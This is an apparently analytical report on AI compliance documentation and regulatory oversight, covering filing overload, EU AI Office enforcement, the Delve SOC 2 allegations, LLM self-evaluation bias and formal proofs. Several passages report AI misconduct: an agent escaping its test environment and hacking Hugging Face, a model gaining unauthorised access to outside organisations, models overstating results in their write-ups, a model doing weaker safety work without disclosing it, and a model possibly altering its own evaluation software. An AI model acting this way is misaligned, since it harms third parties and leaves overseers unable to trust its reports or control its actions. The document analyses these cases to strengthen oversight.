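*Are XBRL files being accessed?* (2018) was prompted by a debate in Congress about exempting small companies from tagging, on the argument that their investors ignored the data. It counted 12,483,699 requests for 5,016 filings by 880 small companies between 2012 and 2015, of which 61 per cent were for XBRL files and 39 per cent for the ordinary documents. By contrast, later research found that private investors opened the ordinary HTML report far more often than the raw XBRL data or the Excel version. They also preferred readable pages generated from the tags to the tagged data itself.

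The two findings may both be right. The first works out at nearly 2,500 requests per filing, which is high for a small company's accounts. Software that downloads every new filing for a data vendor probably made many of those requests. A private investor who then looks up the company's debts on a website that uses the vendor's data benefits from the tags without opening an XBRL file. Download counts can therefore overstate how many people read the filings while understating how many use the data.

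Demand also varies with the subject. The SEC publishes datasets compiled from Form 13F, in which large investment managers list their shareholdings. The public downloaded these datasets more than 2.6 million times between August 2022 and February 2026, or about 62,000 times a month. The page with tagged data on the risks and returns of mutual funds had 20,204 views in a year, or about 1,700 a month. Views and downloads are different measures, but that doesn't explain such a large gap. People want to know what successful investors are buying. Few would have a similar reason to download an AI provider's risk-management file, even if it were public.

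### When every bank cries wolf

Software can read every filing, but people still have to deal with what it finds. Financial authorities have had this problem for decades with reports on money laundering. Banks must report transactions they find suspicious, and risk a fine if they fail to report one that turns out to be criminal.

In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts modelled how fines affect banks' reporting of suspicious transactions. A bank knows its customers better than the authorities do, and the authorities can't see how carefully it has checked them or how suspicious it is. They can punish it only for criminal transactions that it failed to report. A moderate fine makes the bank watch its customers more closely. A very high fine makes it report transactions that it hardly suspects, which makes the serious cases harder to find. If the bank reports everything,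 the authorities learn no more about where to look than if it had reported nothing.

In a simplified model, the bank files a report when the chance of laundering multiplied by the fine exceeds the cost of the report. The threshold for that chance is therefore the cost divided by the fine. The amounts below are invented.

| | Cost of one report | Fine for a missed case | Bank reports if the chance exceeds |
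|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $50 | $50,000 | 0.1% |
| Heavier fine | $50 | $500,000 | 0.01% |
| AI writes the report | $5 | $50,000 | 0.01% |
| AI writes it, and the authority charges $45 | $50 | $50,000 | 0.1% |

Takáts suggested lower fines and a fee for each report. The argument matters for automated filing because, as the third row shows, cutting the cost of a report to a tenth lowers the threshold as much as a tenfold increase in the fine would, even though the authority has changed nothing.

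Official figures suggest that authorities already receive more reports than they can use. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that authorities investigate only about 10 per cent of suspicious transaction reports further, a share that had not changed since 2006. The other 90 per cent may still be useful, because an investigator may find one in a database years later and use it to connect two accounts. The constant share also doesn't show that reports are getting worse, which Takáts's model would predict when fines rise. But it does show that collecting reports and investigating them are separate problems.

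The law usually decides whether an AI provider has to file, whereas a bank decides for itself whether a transaction is suspicious. The provider's equivalent of a needless report is a needless entry, such as a trivial risk listed so that nobody can later accuse it of leaving something out. The consultants who gave minor aircraft hazards as much space as catastrophic ones had the same incentive. A word limit works a little like a fee, because each trivial entry leaves less space for something else, and it would be less odd than charging providers per risk. The EU's form for general-purpose models recommends such limits.

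### Sixteen faults in 515 warnings

Overload can also develop when nobody files defensively. Suppose an authority's software flags 80 per cent of faulty filings, but also 5 per cent of sound ones. At first the authority receives 1,000 filings, 20 of them faulty. Then the law extends the filing duty to another 9,000 providers, whose systems are all harmless.

| | 1,000 filings, 20 faulty | 10,000 filings, 20 faulty |
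|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 80% of 20 = 16 | 80% of 20 = 16 |
| False flags | 5% of 980 = 49 | 5% of 9,980 = 499 |
| All flags | 65 | 515 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 25% | 3% |
| Faults found if staff can check 65 flags | 16 | About 2 |

The software is as good as before and still catches the same 16 faults. But staff who used to find a real fault in about one in four flags now have to check about 32 flags to find one. If they have time for only 65 flags and pick them at random, they will find about two of the 16 faults. They may also start to expect false alarms and check each flag less carefully.

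To get back to 65 flags, the authority would need software that wrongly flags only about 0.5 per cent of sound filings, a tenth of the earlier rate. Structured data may help, since fewer misread figures should mean fewer false flags. The software could also rank the flags by how serious the fault would be, so that staff start with the worst.

The result depends on the new filers being harmless. If faults had grown in proportion to filings, 10,000 filings would contain 200 faulty ones, and the software would raise 650 flags, of which 160, still a quarter, would be correct. Staff with time to check 65 flags would find 16 faults, as they did originally, but would leave another 144 flagged faults unexamined.

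### The New York hiring audit

New York City has one of the few AI disclosure laws old enough for an outside audit of its enforcement. Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and notify candidates of the tool's use. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes the New York State Comptroller's audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025.

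The audit results came out in December 2025. The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews and the handling of complaints, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The audit made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to most of them.

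One person could review 32 companies in a few weeks, so overload can't explain a gap of 17 to one. According to the Comptroller's notice, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when an employer neither disclosed that it used AI nor posted an audit. Better formatting wouldn't have done much either, because in those cases there was nothing to read. The 17 cases are only potential violations, and some of the employers may have good arguments that the law doesn't cover their tools, but the department had not asked them.

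A missing filing is easy to spot only if the regulator knows who should have filed. The SEC has a list of every company with registered shares, so software can find the ones that haven't filed an annual report. New York has no list of employers that screen applicants with AI. The EU will have the same difficulty with high-risk systems, because its database won't contain providers that ignored the law or never realised it applied to them. To find them, an authority would have to look elsewhere, for example at job advertisements, public contracts or complaints from rejected applicants.

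### The AI Office's first four months

The EU's AI Office works from a much shorter list, because few companies develop general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from them, evaluate their models, order changes and impose fines. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the authorities, thinks the requests show that the Office expects providers to have their documentation ready. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, received extra questions.

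The requests went to more than 30 providers, according to the TIC's en la Web blog post *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). That fits the "dozens" of companies in the headline of Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Some requests concerned safety, while others concerned copyright and went mainly to providers that had not joined voluntary talks with the Office or had not published a summary of their training data. With the copyright requests, the Office was acting on missing filings, which New York's department had struggled to do. The Office's task was easier because the summaries have to be public and the AI Accountability Lab had already counted 20 missing summaries.

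The Office also appears to have read what some companies sent voluntarily. In the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office asked both companies for more information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It isn't clear whether these requests were part of the August round. This is the best evidence so far that the Office questions the documents it receives and doesn't just log them.

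But the Office was responding to incidents that were already in the news. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post. No routine filing had warned the Office, and perhaps none could have. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), and legal experts disagree about whether it covers the two incidents.

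*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September the Commission's spokesman called the Act "fully enforced" and said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. "Fully" is an exaggeration, because most of the duties for high-risk systems are still postponed. The providers' answers are confidential, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the Office has checked them or whether any provider has changed a model as a result.

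None of this has depended on structured data. The Office wrote letters, read documents and asked follow-up questions, all of which it could have done with paper files. That may be the sensible way to supervise about 30 companies.

### Thirty-six people

Estimates of the Office's staff vary with what is being counted.

| Source | Count |
|---|---|
| Stan, July 2026 | 36 people in the unit that evaluates models |
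| Uuk, October 2026 | About 40 in the AI safety unit |
| Agence Europe | More than 140 in the whole Office, over 40 of them in AI safety |

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the lowest figure. The highest comes from a parliamentary answer by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. She also said that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Office is also hiring. In July, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) that 38 more people would begin monitoring AI companies. Eight think tanks want the enforcement team to grow to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

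The Office has 36 people for just over 30 providers, or about one each, which is generous compared with the SEC's 1,830 filings per reviewer. The staff can read everything they receive, but testing it is harder because a single evaluation of a leading model may occupy several specialists for weeks, and the companies release new models every few months. Machine-readable answers would save the Office some reading but would help little with testing.

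Supervising high-risk systems will be more like the SEC's work. There may be thousands of providers, many of them small, and national authorities will do most of the supervising. Software that can search and compare files would be much more useful to them than to the AI Office, provided they have the tools to read the files. FedRAMP couldn't assume that even US federal agencies had such tools. Many of the national authorities are far from ready. Member states had until August 2025 to name a single point of contact for supervision under the Act, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had reportedly told the Commission who theirs was.

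## Can a system, or its maker, document itself?

Auditors are not supposed to check their own work. In the United States, an accountant who has kept a listed company's books can't then audit them, because she has little reason to report her own mistakes and might not notice them. The SEC, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, and the board that oversees listed companies' auditors each have their own independence rules. In 2020 the SEC relaxed its rules and brought them closer to the other two sets, according to *Auditor Independence* (2024). The SEC's chair at the time thought very strict rules could do unintended harm.

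Independent review guards against reviewers who want a favourable result and reviewers who share the author's blind spots. A fine gives a reviewer a reason to report mistakes but doesn't help her see them. A colleague with nothing to gain may still miss an error if she makes the same assumptions as the author. A language model has no fee to lose, so blind spots are the bigger worry when it checks its own text, but the company that runs it has a product to sell and may still want a favourable result.

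AI compliance can break the principle in four ways.

| Conflict | Who writes | Who checks | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The provider | The same provider | The provider wants to sell the system |
| Paid compliance tool | The vendor's software | An auditor the vendor recommends | Both earn more from quick approvals |
| Self-evaluation | A model | The same model, or test software it has altered | The model overlooks its own errors |
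| One model on both sides | The provider's model | The regulator's copy of a similar model | Both make the same mistakes |

### The provider's own declaration

For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act relies on self-declaration. The provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, signs an EU declaration of conformity and puts the system on the market. Except for some biometric systems, no notified body has to review the file first. According to the Act's recitals, this is because existing certifiers know product safety and these systems pose different risks.

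Another advantage of self-declaration is that the provider knows the system better than any outside assessor could. Self-declaration can work if authorities later check enough files closely enough that a false declaration isn't worth the risk, as in the earlier example of careful and careless providers.

### What Delve's customers alleged

Many companies hire a vendor to help with the evidence. Delve, founded in 2023, sells software that prepares companies for security audits, and by 2025 it had raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation. Its main product is for SOC 2 reports, in which a licensed accountant gives an opinion on a company's security controls. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. Business customers often insist on seeing a SOC 2 report before they buy software.

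According to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, an anonymous account accused Delve on 18 March 2026 of producing fraudulent reports. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, described how a group of customers had compared notes and analysed 494 SOC 2 reports from a leaked spreadsheet. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, summarised the allegation as 493 of the 494 reports being nearly identical, but DeepDelver's figure counts reports that contain the same sentence about security software on employees' devices. A shared sentence proves little, since all those companies might really run such software.

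The 259 Type II reports are stronger evidence. DeepDelver found the same test procedures and results in every one, including four controls that the auditor supposedly couldn't test at any of the companies.

| Control | Why the auditor couldn't test it, in all 259 reports |
|---|---|
| The company documents security incidents and learns from them | No incidents occurred |
| The company tells staff about significant changes in key roles | No such changes occurred |
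| The company deletes a customer's data when the customer leaves | No customer left |
| The company has cybersecurity insurance | No cyber incidents occurred |

The last reason doesn't fit its control, because an auditor can ask to see an insurance policy whether or not anyone has been hacked. The second is hard to believe across so many companies. If each had a 5 per cent chance of a significant change in a key role during the audit period, the chance that none of the 259 had one would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about two in a million. DeepDelver concedes that there may have been no security incidents, but points out that the sentence reporting this is missing the same word in every report.

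DeepDelver also found drafts that already contained the auditor's verdict, for customers who had not yet supplied a signature, a description of their company or a network diagram. The platform allegedly let customers adopt ready-made board minutes and ten default risks with a click. The author's own company adopted security policies that it knew were inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them. So the customer shared the vendor's interest in finishing quickly, and only the auditor had a duty to object.

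### Delve's answer and the accountants' response

Delve denied the allegations in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. The company said it gives customers a draft to edit, after which independent licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final report. It said reports overlap because many customers adopt the same set of controls from standard frameworks. It called its pre-filled minutes and policies "starting points only".

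Standard frameworks explain identical lists of controls well, and perhaps identical test procedures, but not why 259 companies would have identical results. The results in the drafts could have been placeholders that the auditors later replaced, but DeepDelver compared some final reports with their drafts and found no difference except the auditor's digital signature. The auditors' working papers would be better evidence than either side's account, because they should record who tested what, for which company and on what day.

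Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later apologised to customers for the trouble and admitted that the company had fallen short of its own standard. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, he offered active customers free new audits, removed some audit firms from Delve's network and stopped all automation that touched the auditors' work. He also accused an attacker of buying Delve's service under false pretences, copying its data and using it in a smear campaign. This accusation may bear on the accusers' motives, but it also supports the authenticity of the leaked spreadsheet, since Kaushik describes the attacker copying it.

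None of this is a finding against Delve. On 21 May, Chio, who runs a supplier-risk assessment company, noted that the allegations remained unproven. The audit firm that DeepDelver describes as Delve's preferred SOC 2 partner has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that Delve had disappeared from the directory of Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it.

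The AICPA has acted on the wider problem without naming Delve, and accountants were complaining about it before the story broke. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published in February, a member of the institute's SOC 2 working group said the reports of some high-volume firms were "all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". The article also describes real benefits of the tools, such as letting an auditor connect to a client's systems and collect evidence automatically, where the client used to send dozens of screenshots.

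In May the AICPA told its peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work, that a firm's SOC 2 audits don't meet professional standards if their reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that one file often doesn't reveal this, so a reviewer who suspects a problem may select about five audits by different partners and compare them.

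Structured filing would make that comparison much easier. A regulator with 259 reports in defined fields could count in seconds how many list the same control as untested, revealing a pattern that a careful reader of any single report would miss. This would work even if a language model had reworded every report, as long as the software compared the results rather than the wording. DeepDelver claims that Delve's product contains hardly any AI, while Delve points to more than 600 automated tests. If DeepDelver is right, a template with blanks for the company's name was enough to produce the reports.

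### Models that judge their own work

Language models tend to favour text they have written. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then showed each model its own summary beside one by a person or another model. They asked the model separately which summary was better and which it had written. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries nearly three-quarters of the time. The researchers also trained the two weaker models to recognise their own summaries, and the better a model became at this, the more strongly it preferred them. This suggests that recognition causes the preference, though the training might have affected both.

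A model may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this with questions that had verifiable answers, such as mathematics problems. Much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified. But when a strong model had answered incorrectly, it was particularly likely to favor its own answer anyway. Having the model reason at length before judging reduced this tendency.

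This matters for compliance. Suppose a model compares its answers with a rival's on 30 questions that only one of the two got right.

| | Questions | Model prefers its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, rival wrong | 25 | 24 |
| Model wrong, rival right | 5 | 4 |

The model's judgement is correct 25 times out of 30 (24 plus 1), or 83 per cent, but it catches only one of the model's five errors, and the purpose of a compliance check is to find those errors. An average score for a model's reliability as a judge can hide this weakness.

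Reporting on one's own experiments is closer to what an AI provider does. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and their write-ups overstated the results. Epoch AI could check the write-ups against the results, but an official with only the write-ups would have formed too favourable an impression. This was one research task, so it doesn't show how often compliance files would exaggerate. In November 2026 OpenAI also reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done weaker work on some safety research tasks and had not disclosed it.

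### Fixing the test that measures you

Developers already use their models to help run the tests reported in the developers' documentation. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the report on tests and risks published with the model, discloses that staff used the model to debug its own evaluation software, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers didn't intend, could influence the tests meant to measure it. The disclosure is useful because an assessor can ask which test programs the model changed and have somebody else inspect them. The assessor would also want to know which parts of a system card a model had drafted.

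A model could distort such a test unintentionally. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. The scoring program has two faults: it rejects 20 correct answers because they contain a comma, as in "1,000", and accepts 20 wrong answers because it reads only their first word. The faults cancel out, so the program gives the correct score of 90 per cent. If the model looks through its apparent failures, it will find and fix the comma problem, and the score will rise to 92 per cent. Nobody will look for the other fault, because nobody investigates answers marked as correct. Human engineers make this mistake too, but a second person might also examine the successes.

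### One model on both sides

If a provider uses a language model to write its file and the regulator uses a similar model to read it, the two models may agree because they share blind spots. The problem is still mostly hypothetical, since high-risk providers don't yet have to produce their files. But the model card study came close to it, because Gemini was part of the jury that checked Gemini's cards.

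If a set of files has 1,000 entries and 50 are wrong, a regulator's model that misses 20 per cent of the errors will leave 10. If the model comes from the same family as the provider's and misses 70 per cent, it will leave 35. The official can't tell which case she is facing, because she sees only the errors the software found.

Using a checker from another company probably helps, but less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent expected by chance with three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*,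 Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

A regulator could measure how independent its checker is by planting 20 false entries in test files written by the kind of model that providers use, and counting how many the checker finds. If it finds only six, the regulator knows not to rely on it. The planted errors would need to resemble real ones. Even then, a provider that can buy the same checker could reword its file until it passes.

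### Logs that the model can't edit

Another reply is to take evidence from records that neither the model nor its documentation team can alter. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A provider can also make a log tamper-evident by including in each entry a short code calculated from the previous one, so that a changed entry no longer matches the code that follows it. The provider could still secretly recalculate all the codes, unless it regularly deposits the latest one with somebody outside the company.

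This protects what is in the log, but the provider can still leave results out. In the earlier example of a pass mark, a chatbot resisted 182 of 200 hostile prompts, or 91 per cent, and needed 92 per cent to pass. Suppose 91 per cent is its true long-run rate. On a fresh set of 200 prompts, it would have slightly more than a one-in-three chance of passing by luck. If the provider tried ten sets, the chance of at least one pass would be about 99 per cent. The provider could then log only a passing run, and every figure in the file would be genuine.

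An authority could prevent this by requiring the provider to register each test before running it and to report the result of every registered test. The provider could still practise on an unregistered copy of the system, but practice wouldn't guarantee a pass if the authority chose the prompts for the registered run. The choice of prompts is therefore as important as the security of the log.

### A name at the bottom

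A person who signs a compliance file has a personal reason to care whether it is true. The AI Act requires the declaration of conformity to include the name and function of the person who signs it. US law goes much further for company accounts, where executives who knowingly certify false reports can go to prison. A named person can also answer questions about why the company chose a particular test. A model may be unable to do this reliably if it no longer has the original conversation.

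A signature doesn't prove that the signatory read the file. The independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case signed it off without reading the reports. Automation makes this more likely, because software can produce pages far faster than a person can read them. The AICPA seems to have recognised the same danger, since its *Reviewer Alert* (May 2026) lists the hours spent on SOC 2 engagements as a risk factor. An AI regulator could also ask how long the signatory spent on the file, which parts she checked against the original evidence and what changed as a result. If she spent 20 minutes on 300 pages, the regulator would have enough reason to examine the file.

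### Who hires the outside auditor

SOC 2 reports are outside audits, the traditional safeguard against self-review, but if the allegations against Delve are true, the auditors were independent only on paper. *SOC engagements*, ethics guidance published by the Journal of Accountancy in April 2026, describes the terms in contracts between tool vendors and auditors that can undermine the auditors' independence.

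| Term | How it can weaken the audit |
|---|---|
| The vendor refers most of the auditor's clients | The auditor could lose them after a critical report |
| The vendor sells the audit as part of a package and sets the fee | The auditor can't charge for extra work |
| The vendor sets the deadline | The auditor may stop before collecting enough evidence |
| The auditor must pay the vendor for access to evidence | The auditor may do without some of it |
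| The two may not disparage each other | The auditor may not be able to tell the client about faults in the tool |

The guidance tells auditors to turn down work if such terms would prevent them from meeting professional standards. That is hard for a small firm that gets most of its clients from one vendor. A regulator could change the incentive by choosing the auditor itself or drawing one at random from an approved list, with the provider still paying. But rotation and random selection work only where there are enough qualified auditors, and few organisations can test a leading AI model. Strict independence rules would exclude some of these organisations because they also do business with the model's developer, which is the kind of side effect the SEC's chair had in mind in 2020.

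The accounting profession is now moving into AI auditing. On 18 October 2026, AICPA announced on its *Audit & Assurance* news page a service for auditing AI systems, together with AIUC, a company that arranges insurance for AI agents. An insurer that has to pay when a system fails has a better reason to want an accurate audit than a vendor that earns money when the client passes. Ten days later, AICPA proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria that auditors use to assess controls and sought public comment on them (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*), though better criteria won't help much where an auditor doesn't carry out the tests.

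### Proofs that anyone can check

An official can accept a machine-checkable proof without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it, or whether the author was honest or careful. Somebody first states the property to be proved in a formal language. The model then writes an argument in small logical steps, and a separate program, the proof checker, rejects the proof unless each step follows from the earlier ones. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written such proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem.

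This is the opposite of the earlier signalling example, in which AI made a convincing imitation easy to produce. A false claim about the software has no valid proof, so a careless provider can't produce one however much it spends. In some cases Claude had to patch bugs in a library before it could prove the property, so producing the evidence also made the software safer. Proofs like these used to take far too much work for routine compliance. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

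Each proof guarantees only what its statement covers. One shows that certain test programs, built from a library for a type of computer chip, can't crash with a memory error. It applies only to programs that do one thing at a time and to inputs up to a set size. A user who relies on it must also trust the proof checker and the assumptions about how the hardware behaves.

Most of what the AI Act covers is harder to state formally. The provider of the loan model might prove that it always gives the same decision to two applicants who differ only in their recorded gender. A model that never receives the applicant's gender satisfies this automatically, but it could still reject people in occupations that employ mostly women, and the proof would remain valid. "The model treats men and women fairly" has no agreed formal statement, and "staff oversee the model properly" is a claim about people,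 which no proof about software can establish.

The choice of property therefore needs the same independence as any other part of an audit. If a provider's own model writes both the statement and the proof, it can choose a statement that is easy to prove but reveals little about the risk. A computer can check the proof quickly, but a person outside the provider has to read the statement and decide whether it is worth proving.
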